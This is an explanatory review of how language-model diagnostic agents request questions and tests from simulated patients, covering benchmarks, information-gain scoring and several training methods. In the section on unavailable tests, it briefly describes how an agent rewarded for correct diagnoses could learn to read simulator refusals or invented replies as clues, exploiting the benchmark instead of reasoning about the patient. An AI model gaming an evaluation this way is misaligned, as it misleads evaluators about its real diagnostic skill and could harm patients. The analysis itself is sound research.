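# How language-model diagnostic agents gather evidence and decide when to stop under limits on turns and tests

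## Diagnosis as a series of requests

A diagnostic agent is a language model that requests information about a patient and then gives a diagnosis. It starts with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint. On each turn it makes a request (a question for the patient, a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan), reads the reply, and then either makes another request or names a disease. Researchers mostly test these agents on simulated patients. A second program, the simulator, which is often also a language model, answers the agent's requests from a case record that the agent cannot see.

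The arrangement copies a textbook account of how doctors think. A patient with chest pain might have a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, acid reflux or a strained muscle, and clinicians call such a list of candidates the differential diagnosis. In the 1970s researchers watched doctors and students think aloud while they interviewed people trained to play patients. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early on and then collected information to confirm or refute them. Students did the same, according to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, but the experts had better hypotheses. Each new finding can be described as raising the odds of some diseases and lowering those of others, though *Transforming clinical reasoning* notes that clinicians rarely calculate anything. Much everyday diagnosis is faster. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning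 in primary care* describes most reasoning in general practice as intuitive, with some evidence of deliberate hypothesis testing in complex cases, which are the kind that simulators tend to use.

### From examination papers to simulated patients

Programs that diagnose step by step are much older than language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) counts Gorry and Barnett's 1968 work on kidney disease among the early examples. Such systems needed explicit probabilities linking findings to diseases. Experts had to supply these probabilities, and that labour kept the systems from spreading.

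Language models don't need such a table, but for several years researchers tested their medical ability mainly with examination questions. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentClinic* that scores on the US medical licensing examination rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023. An examination question puts the history, findings and test results into one paragraph, so the model doesn't have to decide what to ask.

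In the full-context setting, the model receives the whole case at once, whereas in the active setting it sees only the opening complaint and must request everything else. An early comparison by Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, found that GPT-4 named the right disease in 48.6% of written cases, but in only 26.4% when it had to interview a simulated patient. These scores are now out of date. Many interactive simulators appeared in 2024 and 2025, including MediQ, which tests whether a model asks for missing information, AgentClinic, which added examinations and tests, and the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark of Nori and colleagues, which put a price on the tests.

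Newer models are still less accurate when they have to ask for information than when they are given the full case. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once with the full case and once as an encounter of up to 50 turns. They then removed the diagnoses from the transcripts of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, and had the other six models diagnose the cases from those transcripts. The percentages include both fully and partly correct diagnoses.

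| Model | Full-context setting | Active setting | Diagnosing from GLM's transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

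Llama 4 Scout's score doubled when it was given complete cases instead of having to ask questions, so its choice of questions accounted for much of its weakness. GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given complete cases but third when it had to ask for the information.

The size of the gap needs careful interpretation. A complete case includes results that may nearly settle the diagnosis, such as a biopsy report, so the full-context score is a ceiling that even a sensible workup might not reach. Some of the loss may also come from the form of the evidence. When Johri and colleagues condensed finished interviews into a single paragraph, GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9% with no new facts, although the gain nearly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. The seven models also exclude larger reasoning models, which Ravenda and colleagues left to future work.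 *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller average drop of 12.75 percentage points across 15 older models in a simulator named ROUNDS-Bench. Accuracy falls in all three studies, but the size of the drop depends a good deal on the simulator.

### One episode, step by step

An episode is one case from the opening complaint to the diagnosis. The notation of Ravenda and colleagues is simple enough to use throughout:

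- x_0 is the opening complaint, the only thing the agent knows at the start.
- a_t is the agent's action on turn t.
- o_t is the simulator's reply to that action.
- h_t is the history after turn t, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- T is the stopping time, the number of the turn on which the agent issues its diagnosis.

Written out, the history is a growing list:

`h_t = (x_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_t, o_t)`

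On turn t, the agent reads h_(t−1) and picks a_t. If a_t is a request, the simulator looks in the hidden record and returns o_t, a_t and o_t join the history, and the next turn begins. If a_t is a diagnosis, the episode ends and T = t. Most simulators also set a turn limit, T_max, at which the agent must give a diagnosis even without enough evidence. *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) adds a third way to end, in which a separate controller refers the case to a clinician.

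Take an invented patient, a 52-year-old woman who has had chest pain for six hours. Her hidden record contains the following:

- The pain is sharp, began suddenly and gets worse when she breathes in.
- She had a knee operation three weeks ago, and her left calf is swollen.
- Her electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) shows a fast heartbeat and nothing else abnormal.
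- Her troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is normal.
- A CT scan of the lung arteries shows a clot.

The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The record has no result for D-dimer, a blood test that makes a clot unlikely when normal, because her doctors went straight to the scan.

| Turn | Agent's action (a_t) | Simulator's reply (o_t) | Differential afterwards |
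|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | "Woman, 52, chest pain for six hours" (x_0) | Heart attack, pulmonary embolism, torn aorta, reflux, strained muscle |
| 1 | Ask what the pain is like and how it began | Sharp, sudden, worse on breathing in | Pulmonary embolism and strained muscle move up |
| 2 | Request an ECG | Heart rate 112, otherwise normal | Heart attack less likely, though still possible |
| 3 | Request a D-dimer | No result available | Unchanged |
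| 4 | Request a CT scan of the lung arteries | Clot in an artery of the right lung | Pulmonary embolism |
| 5 | Diagnose pulmonary embolism | Episode ends, T = 5 | |

The unanswered request in turn 3 produced no medical finding but still used up a turn, and it is now part of the history that the agent reads. The agent reached the right diagnosis even though it never asked about recent operations, examined the leg or requested the troponin. If it had settled on a strained muscle after turn 2, the diagnosis would have been premature, because the decisive scan was in the record and available on request.

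### What fits into one action

Most simulators offer four kinds of action: asking about the patient's history, performing a physical examination, ordering a named test, and giving the final diagnosis. *CDEG* (2026) adds a search of general medical knowledge, which returns facts about diseases but none about the patient. Requests usually have to be specific. In Nori and colleagues' benchmark, an agent must order a complete blood count by name because "blood work" is too vague. Ravenda and colleagues' simulated patient answers only the question asked, since a talkative patient would reveal the whole script, giving the agent the full context instead of making it ask for information.

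Many simulators allow one action per turn. Zhan and colleagues adopted the rule to make the agent set priorities, because an agent that can order everything at once never has to decide which test matters most. *STAGE-Med* (2026) likewise permits one question or one examination per step, with six steps by default, on the grounds that patients tire of long encounters and examinations cost money. The rule is also practical because every reply in the transcript belongs to exactly one request. In an emergency department, however, a doctor would order the ECG and the blood tests together.

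Other designs let the agent make several requests at once. Nori and colleagues' agents can ask several questions or order several tests in one turn, but not both. *MedAction* (2026) defines an action as a set of tests, and *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) lets the agent make more than one request before it reads the results.

Replies also differ in how much information they contain. In Zhan and colleagues' setup, one request for "History of Present Illness" covers the whole story of the complaint, which may partly explain why their models lost less accuracy. A question in *CDEG* covers one item of history. *DiagTrace* (2026), where the agent already knows the diagnosis and has to reconstruct the path to it, returns at most one recorded event per request. An agent might need three turns for the woman with chest pain in one simulator and ten in another, so a turn count means little without the simulator's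 rules.

### Where the hidden records come from

Developers build hidden records from finished cases because they cannot go back and run tests that a patient's doctors skipped. The main sources are examination questions, published case reports and hospital records. Zhan and colleagues drew 224 of their 468 cases from US and Indian medical examinations, 118 from published reports and 126 from hospital data. A language model sorted each text into six sections, from patient details to test results, and wrote "None" where the source gave no information. A second check looked for invented details.

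In the active setting, most models averaged above 50% on the examination cases, while the average on published reports was below 35%. Zhan and colleagues say this is because examination questions contain little irrelevant detail and similar ones were probably in the models' training data.

Published reports come with a well-established diagnosis and a detailed workup. Ravenda and colleagues split each report into a script for the simulated patient, a register of examinations and tests with their results, and the reference diagnosis. They left out patients who could not speak for themselves. But the journal picks cases for their teaching value, and Nori and colleagues point out that their set includes no one who is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Such a benchmark cannot measure how often an agent diagnoses serious disease in patients who do not have it.

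Cases drawn from hospital records involve more common illnesses. Wu and Rus, for example, built 1,834 episodes of abdominal pain from MIMIC, a research collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. But doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis, which influences what they include. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured this effect by giving four small open models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and having them choose among 50 disease groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given information recorded at or before arrival, 39.7% when given summaries of the kind that benchmark builders generate, and 45.3% when given the history in the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diseases did not narrow the gap. Zhu and colleagues treat this gap as an upper bound on the effect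 of hindsight, because patients could have told the emergency doctor some of the extra detail, and MIMIC has no note of those conversations.

How much this distorts an active test depends partly on how much text the agent gets before it requests anything. Wu and Rus include the written history of the illness in the opening state, whereas Ravenda and colleagues open with one sentence. Even a short opening can reveal a lot. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 roughly the first 40 words of difficult published cases. Its list of ten diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%.

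### Grading the answer

The agent answers in free text, so it can word the same diagnosis in different ways, such as "PE", "pulmonary embolism" or "clot in a lung artery". Most benchmarks therefore use a second language model to decide whether the answer matches the reference diagnosis. Schmidgall et al. have it answer yes or no. Ravenda et al. and Zhan et al. use three levels (correct, partly correct, incorrect). Nori et al. use a five-point scale and accept the top two points, reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same for answers that score this high.

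The results depend heavily on whether partly correct answers count as successes. Suppose the agent had answered "venous thromboembolism", a broader term that covers clots in the leg as well as the lung. That would probably earn a "partly correct", which Ravenda and colleagues count as a success and Zhan and colleagues count as a failure. If only fully correct answers counted, GLM 5.3 Flash would fall from 54.4% to 36.6% in the active setting, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 38.5% to 19.2%.

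The grader may also be wrong. Agreement with doctors can be high when the task is to compare one diagnosis with another. A physician who checked 200 decisions for *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* agreed with 96.5% of them, and the rest were mostly disputes about how specific a label should be. Buckley and colleagues found more reason for doubt when they had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mark the same answers with the same instructions. On difficult journal cases, the three models gave average marks between 71% and 80%, while physicians had given 88%. On a 19-point scale that also rewards reasoning, the models' averages ranged from 57% to 74%. If two benchmarks use different graders, a difference of a few points between them could easily be due to the graders.

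Some benchmarks also use the same model as both the test subject and the grader. Ravenda and colleagues do this with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and Zhan and colleagues do it with DeepSeek-v3. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a grader may miss errors common to its own model family, and that small changes in the grading prompt can alter how strictly it grades. Buckley and colleagues looked for favouritism in their three graders and found no systematic sign of it. The risk is probably smaller when the grader is given the reference diagnosis.

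*MIMIC-Note-Extract* gives its agent a list of 19 conditions, and a program, rather than a grader, checks whether the final line contains the right name. This removes one source of error but also makes the task easier, perhaps much easier. In Johri and colleagues' interviews, GPT-4 scored 26.4% when it had to name the disease unaided and 62.7% when it could choose from four options.

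## How an agent chooses its next question or test

On every turn, the agent has to choose one question or test from hundreds. Decision theory offers two ways to score the options, both of which start from the differential diagnosis, written as probabilities that add up to one. Agents mostly don't calculate either score, but the scores help show what each method of choosing leaves out.

### Information gain and the value of information

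Entropy measures how undecided a differential is. It is zero when one disease is certain, one bit when two diseases are equally likely, and higher when the probability is spread over more diseases. With Y for the patient's disease and h for the history so far:

`H(Y | h) = −Σ_y P(y | h) · log2 P(y | h)`

The expected information gain of a request a is the amount by which the agent expects entropy to fall. The agent hasn't seen the result o yet, so it averages over the possible results:

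`EIG(a | h) = H(Y | h) − Σ_o P(o | h, a) · H(Y | h, a, o)`

This formula has no term for consequences. A test that separates two harmless conditions can score as well as one that separates a harmless condition from a fatal one. The value of information adds a loss L(d, y), the harm done by giving diagnosis d to a patient who has disease y, and a cost c(a) for the test:

`VOI(a | h) = min_d Σ_y P(y | h) · L(d, y) − Σ_o P(o | h, a) · [min_d Σ_y P(y | h, a, o) · L(d, y)] − c(a)`

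The value of a test is the expected loss from diagnosing now, minus the expected loss from diagnosing after the result arrives, minus the cost of the test, c(a). A test that could never change the diagnosis therefore has a value of −c(a).

### One patient, two tests

Suppose the woman's chest pain has three possible causes: heart attack (probability 0.3), pulmonary embolism (0.2) and muscular pain (0.5). The agent can order a troponin test for the heart attack or a CT scan of the lung arteries for the embolism. For simplicity, both tests have the same invented accuracy. Each is positive in 90% of patients with its target disease (the hit rate) and in 10% of those without it (the false-alarm rate).

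The probability of a raised troponin is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.34. Heart attacks account for 0.27 of that, so a raised troponin increases the probability of a heart attack to 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.79. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Result (and its probability) | Heart attack | Pulmonary embolism | Muscular pain | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
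| Troponin raised (0.34) | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Troponin normal (0.66) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| CT shows a clot (0.26) | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| CT clear (0.74) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 1.11 |

The expected entropy after troponin is 0.34 × 0.91 + 0.66 × 1.09 = 1.03 bits, a gain of 0.46 bits. After the CT scan, it is 0.26 × 1.18 + 0.74 × 1.11 = 1.13 bits, a gain of 0.36 bits. Testing troponin reduces uncertainty more because the probability of a heart attack, 0.3, is closer to 0.5 than the probability of an embolism, 0.2.

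If every wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1, the troponin test a loss of 0.01 and the scan a loss of 0.05, troponin is still the better choice. But if the loss for a missed embolism rises to 10, the scan becomes the better choice.

| Score | Troponin | CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain in bits | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Value of information, every error costs 1 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Value of information, a missed embolism costs 10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

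With the heavier penalty, an agent that had to answer immediately would choose embolism, even though it is the least likely of the three diagnoses. That answer has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for muscular pain. Embolism is still the safest answer after a normal troponin result, so the test changes the diagnosis only if troponin is raised. It therefore reduces the expected loss only to 0.73. The scan reduces it to 0.55, because a clear result lets the agent drop embolism.

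With these numbers, the scan becomes the better choice once the penalty for a missed embolism is only about 1.7 times the penalty for any other error. The choice also depends on the other penalties. If a missed heart attack also had a penalty of 10, the two tests would tie before their costs were counted, and the cheaper troponin test would again be the better choice.

Both formulas evaluate only the next request, so they can undervalue a test that helps only in combination with a later one. They also need probabilities for diseases and results, the same requirement that limited the early diagnostic programs.

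### Letting the model pick

The simplest agent chooses its next request without calculating anything. It takes a set of instructions and the history as input and writes the request, often after a few sentences of reasoning. Any ability it has to judge a test's usefulness comes from its training on medical text.

In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini choose three tests for each patient, one at a time, and compared the choices with a fixed list that the same model had drawn up before seeing any patient. In the diabetes cases, both models almost always chose glucose, body mass index and insulin, the three items on the fixed list.

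Choosing tests patient by patient didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On hepatitis C, GPT-4o diagnosed 72.9% of people correctly with its own choices and 75.7% with the fixed list, while GPT-4o mini did better with its own choices (77.0% against 71.8%). The models seem to know which tests are useful in general, but they are worse at working out which one would be useful for a particular patient, given what they already know about that patient.

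### ACTMED: a language model supplies the probabilities

ACTMED, the alternative that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose, puts a language model inside the information-gain calculation. (The general technique, choosing experiments by how much they should change one's beliefs, is called Bayesian experimental design.) The input is a short text about the patient, a suspected disease and a list of available tests. One step goes as follows:

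1. The model estimates the probability p that the patient has the disease.
2. For each candidate test, it invents ten plausible results for this patient.
3. For each invented result, it estimates a new probability q.
4. The program measures how far q has moved from p, averages over the ten results, and orders the test with the highest average.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

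`KL(q ‖ p) = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p))`

The method can divide this score by a function of the test's cost, but every test had the same cost in the experiments. The data covered 157 people in a kidney disease dataset, 112 in a hepatitis C dataset and 768 in a diabetes dataset, plus about 110 cases adapted from AgentClinic, each paired with an artificial healthy counterpart. Every method could order three tests. The kidney disease task was so easy that nearly every method did well. On the other three datasets, GPT-4o scored higher when ACTMED chose the tests than when the model chose them itself: 83.9% compared with 72.9% on hepatitis C, 66.8% compared with 55.0% on diabetes, and 74.6% compared with 68.1% on the AgentClinic cases.

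The hepatitis result looks solid, but the diabetes result is weaker than it seems. GPT-4o gave people without diabetes an average risk of 0.548, which is above the 0.5 cut-off for calling them diabetic. When probabilities are this badly calibrated, a choice of tests can raise accuracy just by lowering the estimates. Three random tests also gave higher accuracy (58.1%) than the model's own choices. The area under the curve is a fairer measure here because it depends on how well the risks rank sick people above healthy ones, not on the cut-off. By that measure, ACTMED's lead on diabetes shrinks (0.803 against 0.783), and using all the tests does slightly better (0.815). Its lead on hepatitis stays large (0.917 against 0.805).

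Another result suggests a problem with the model's probabilities. If they are coherent, the possible new values of q must average out to p, and the expected divergence then equals the expected fall in entropy. Yet Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues found that choosing tests by divergence gave 83.9% accuracy on hepatitis, against 77.0% for entropy. So the model's estimates must be incoherent, or ten samples must be too few, or both. The probabilities in their worked example are also incoherent. The patient's risk of kidney disease starts at 0.20 and becomes 0.65 if creatinine is high and 0.22 if it is normal. Both results raise the risk, so the new values cannot average out to 0.20.

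The method also depends heavily on the model's ability to generate varied test results. Llama 70B often produced the same value in all ten samples, which makes every test look equally predictable. Its hepatitis accuracy was 69.9% with the three tests ACTMED chose, compared with 79.3% with all the tests. The calculation is slow, taking about 20 seconds per candidate test. The method also handles only yes-or-no questions about one disease at a time, so something else has to propose the differential diagnosis.

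### LA-CDM: rewarding the final diagnosis and charging for tests

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many cases, a formula scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is useful because nobody knows the best order of tests, and the method doesn't require anyone to specify it.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built LA-CDM from one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in two roles. A hypothesis agent reads the evidence so far and names the likeliest disease with a confidence from 0 to 10. A decision agent reads the same evidence plus that hypothesis, and either orders a test or gives the diagnosis. Training rotates among three exercises:

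- The hypothesis agent learns to name the recorded diagnosis from incomplete evidence.
- It also learns to report honest confidence. With confidence c rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its reward is log(c) when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong. Being wrong at 0.9 costs 2.3, while being right at 0.9 costs only 0.1, so the best policy is to report the true chance of being right.
- The decision agent receives a fixed reward for a correct final diagnosis, a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and a deduction for each test in proportion to its hospital price. The deductions for ordering every test on the list would exactly cancel the reward for a correct diagnosis.

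The last exercise comes close to measuring the value of information, but it treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad. In the chest pain example, this corresponds to the row where troponin ranks first.

The data came from 2,400 MIMIC patients with appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) or pancreatitis. A tenth of the patients were held back for testing. Accuracy below is the average over the four diseases.

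| Agent | Accuracy | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Same base model, free-form prompting | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM after training | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Model fine-tuned on all results at once | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training made the agent cheaper and more accurate. Its average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.069 to 0.037. The agent also responded to prices. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues retrained it with an extremely high price for a complete blood count, the share of patients who got one dropped from 19.2% to 2.5%.

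Small differences in these results probably mean little. Retraining with almost identical prices lowered accuracy on gallbladder inflammation from 83.6% to 75.0% and raised it on diverticulitis from 75.0% to 83.6%.

A more basic limit is that the agent can learn only from tests that the patients' doctors ordered. It can learn to skip one of those tests, but not to try a different one. The reward for the final answer also doesn't reflect how well the agent investigated the case. A lucky guess after a poor workup gets the same reward as a careful diagnosis, or more if the careful one needed extra tests. In one failed case, the hypothesis agent quickly became confident in the wrong disease, and the decision agent diagnosed it without giving a reason.

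### DiagAgent: practising in a generated clinic

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, got around the missing tests by generating them. Their simulator, DiagGym, is a language model trained on 114,239 hospital records that writes a plausible result for any test, given the patient's background, earlier results and true diagnosis. Their agent, DiagAgent, sees the patient's history but not the diagnosis, and practises against DiagGym with this reward:

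`R = 1 · (correct diagnosis) + 0.5 · (overlap with the doctors' tests) + 1 · (turn bonus)`

The overlap is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent orders most of the tests in the reference workup and few others. The turn bonus is 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns, whether the agent takes 3 or 12, so it discourages longer workups but gives no extra reward for finishing sooner.

On 750 MIMIC cases, the 14-billion-parameter DiagAgent reached about 62.6% accuracy, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next best system. It averaged 6.7 turns, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3. On 1,507 cases from other sources, DiagAgent scored 63.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4 came much closer, at 60.1%.

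Qiu and colleagues also tested how much each part of the training contributed. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 34.9%. Teaching it to imitate recorded workups raised this to 47.6%, reinforcement learning with a reward for the diagnosis alone raised it to 58.3%, and adding the overlap reward raised it to 62.7%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the overlap reward raised accuracy only slightly, from 60.4% to 61.5%, but it raised the overlap score, which reflects how closely the agent's orders match the doctors' orders, from 32.8 to 43.9.

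Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the doctors chose their tests. The overlap reward gives the agent credit for copying an unnecessary test and penalises it for ordering a sensible one that the doctors didn't think of. This is odd, because the generated clinic was meant to let the agent explore.

The bigger worry is that the agent's training and full-length evaluations both took place in DiagGym. Physicians judged 95 of 100 generated workups coherent, but DiagGym generates each result with the diagnosis as an input, so its results may point to the answer more clearly than real ones do. When Qiu and colleagues checked DiagAgent on real records, it named the right disease 87.9% of the time. But the agent read the results of tests from the reference workup, so the score is evidence that it can interpret results and only weak evidence that it can choose tests.

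### Scoring each step

If rewarding only the final answer is too blunt, one remedy is to score each test by what it contributed. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, do this on the same four abdominal diseases, with Llama-3-8B. They first train a diagnosing model and freeze it. Then, for each test in a patient's record, they measure how much its result raises that model's log-probability of the true diagnosis y:

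`G(h, a; y) = log P(y | h, a, o) − log P(y | h)`

A separate planning model is trained to prefer tests with high G. If the probabilities are accurate, the average of G over diseases and results equals the information gain, so the planner is in effect learning the information-gain formula from examples. Shen and colleagues report better accuracy with fewer tests than comparable sequential methods. But G can be computed only for tests with a recorded result, and like information gain, it doesn't account for harm or cost.

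EvoClinician scores each step in words, and it learns without changing the model's weights. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClinician*, call this test-time learning, because the agent improves while it works through a series of cases. After each case:

1. A judge compares the diagnosis with the truth and gives a grade from 0 to 100.
2. A grading model reads the transcript, the grade and the bill, and labels every action as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error.
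3. An editing model turns those labels into short rules in the agent's instructions, such as always asking whether a scalp lump was present at birth. It also stores notable actions, good and bad, in a memory that the agent consults when a similar patient appears.

He and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, Med-Inquire, which has 915 published cases, a price list in artificial units and a fixed turn limit. Compared with a fixed prompt, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's average grade from 48.2 to 59.8 and cut the cost per case from 1,380 to 1,275. It raised GPT-5.1's average grade from 43.6 to 54.2.

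The most useful comparison is between versions of the grader. Without labels for individual actions, the grade dropped to 54.6. When the grader considered only how informative an action was, not whether a cheaper one would have been enough, the grade barely changed (58.6) but the cost jumped to 1,510. This is largely what one would expect from the difference between information gain and the value of information, since an agent that learns only to reduce uncertainty will keep ordering tests.

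EvoClinician's grader needs the correct diagnosis after every case. In a hospital, that diagnosis may arrive weeks later, or never, or be wrong. The grader is also given the final grade before it labels each step, so it may mark down a reasonable test that happened to come back normal. He et al. warn that noisy grading could change the agent's behaviour unpredictably. Med-Inquire's simulated patient makes up details missing from the case report and keeps them consistent with the true diagnosis, so an agent may do well by asking many questions whose answers hint at that diagnosis.

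### MeDxAgent: dividing the work among several agents

Instead of training one model, a developer can give several copies different jobs, as in MAI-DxO, the panel of simulated physicians that Nori and colleagues built. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, are unusually informative about this approach because they tested the parts separately. Their baseline has one agent that asks questions and another that lists three candidate diagnoses with confidence scores after each turn. The interview ends when a score reaches 95% or after 20 turns. The full system adds four components:

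- a summariser that turns the conversation into a clinical note
- a panel of nine specialists and a general physician, each proposing diagnoses
- a search of a medical knowledge graph (a database of links between symptoms and diseases)
- an agent that lists the evidence still missing

None of these calculates information gain. The question agent reads the candidate diagnoses and the list of gaps, then chooses its next question in free text.

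On 4,421 cases, with GPT-4o in every role, the baseline diagnosed 47.1% correctly, MeDxAgent 57.4%, and a model given the complete case 66.8%. MeDxAgent thus recovered 10.3 of the 19.7 points (52.3%) that the baseline lost by having to ask for information.

Trying to narrow the list of candidate diagnoses too early can lower accuracy. Before adding the four components, Sanghvi and colleagues told the question agent to ask whatever would best separate the current candidates, which is roughly what information gain recommends. Accuracy was 51.7% without this instruction, 52.8% when it applied from turn 10, 50.4% from turn 5, and 34.7% from turn 2. This is probably because the right disease often isn't among the three candidates after one or two answers, and questions that separate three wrong diagnoses don't help to find it. The formulas have the same weakness when an agent works from a short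 early list, because they assume that the true disease is on it.

The components interact in ways that are hard to predict. When each was added alone, only the summariser improved accuracy, by about two points. The specialists, the knowledge graph and the missing-evidence agent each lowered it slightly. The missing-evidence agent got more real answers from the patient, but it tended to look for support for the leading diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Yet removing any of the four from the complete system lowered accuracy, to between 54.4% and 56.0%. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that a more varied list of candidates keeps the missing-evidence agent from fixing on one disease.

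It isn't clear how much of this carries over to other models. Sanghvi and colleagues developed the design on GPT-4o and ran it unchanged on Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, where the average gains were only 2.3 and 3.0 points. On the cases drawn from PubMed reports, the full system did worse than the plain baseline with both models, scoring 63.8% compared with 69.4% on Grok and 60.5% compared with 65.8% on DeepSeek.

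## Unavailable tests and repeated requests

The hidden record contains only what the patient's doctors did, so even a sensible agent will sometimes request a test that has no recorded result, such as the D-dimer in the chest pain example. The simulator's reply to such a request can change the diagnosis, the bill and what the agent requests next.

### Refusing or inventing a result

The simplest reply to a request for an unavailable test is a fixed refusal. ROUNDS-Bench, Zhan and colleagues' simulator, replies "This test was not performed yet" when the agent requests a test that is not in the record. The request uses one of the agent's ten turns but costs no money, since the tests have no prices.

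Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, also charge the agent for test requests that are refused. In EDBench-CP, their simulator of emergency chest pain, a CT angiogram (a scan of the blood vessels in the chest) costs $281 even if the patient never had one. Wu and colleagues compare this to hospital billing, but a hospital would carry out the scan it charged for.

*DDx-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of brain and spine imaging, gives the agent six requests per case and deducts one for every unavailable or duplicate request. It gives the agent a reason for each refusal: the agent repeated a request, asked for a scan it had already seen, or asked for one that matches nothing in the record.

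In the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark by Nori and colleagues, a language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file. It originally answered "Not Available" to requests for findings missing from the file. In pilot studies with physicians and models, this reply revealed which requests departed from the published case's diagnostic path and discouraged other reasonable approaches. The Gatekeeper now makes up a finding that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. DiagGym, by Qiu and colleagues, generates every result, including those of tests the patient actually had.

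| Simulator | Reply when the record has no result | What the request costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ROUNDS-Bench | Fixed refusal | One of 10 turns |
| DDx-TRACE | Refusal with a reason | One of 6 requests |
| EDBench-CP | Fixed refusal | One of 20 steps and the full price |
| Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark | Invented result, not marked as such | The full price |
| DiagGym | Generated result, as for every other test | One turn |

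### What a refusal gives away

A refusal contains no medical finding, but it does contain information about the patient's doctors. Suppose the woman with chest pain has a 20% chance of a pulmonary embolism before any tests. Suppose also that doctors scan 90% of the patients who turn out to have an embolism and 20% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) If the simulator refuses the scan, the probability of an embolism becomes:

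`0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.03`

When the simulator refuses a scan, the agent could almost rule out embolism without having learned anything about the patient's body. This inference would fail in a clinic, where the agent itself would decide whether she gets a scan. An agent trained in a simulator that refuses tests, and rewarded for correct diagnoses, could easily learn to make the inference anyway.

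Refusals also penalise agents for orders that may be reasonable. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that orders a second troponin test when the real team ordered only one. The agent gets no result, and the order still counts against it.

An agent makes a different kind of error when it treats a missing result as a normal one. A normal D-dimer would make a clot unlikely, but a missing one does not change the differential. If the agent in the example had confused the two, it might have dropped the correct diagnosis just before the scan that confirmed it.

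The wording of a reply can encourage a model to mistake missing information for a negative finding. When a model asks about a symptom that the record doesn't mention, ROUNDS-Bench may reply that the patient denies it. Zhan and colleagues describe such replies as a signal that the information is "absent or negative", but a case report that never mentions the patient's calves is not evidence that they were normal. They did not count how often models drew a false conclusion from these replies.

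### How far to trust an invented result

An invented result avoids both problems, since the agent can't tell that it has requested a test missing from the patient's record. But nobody can check that result against the patient.

The available checks are therefore indirect. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented. The reviewers flagged eight as potentially problematic and, after discussion, decided that none gave the diagnosis away. This is good evidence against obvious leaks, but little evidence about whether the invented findings were right, which the reviewers had no way of knowing.

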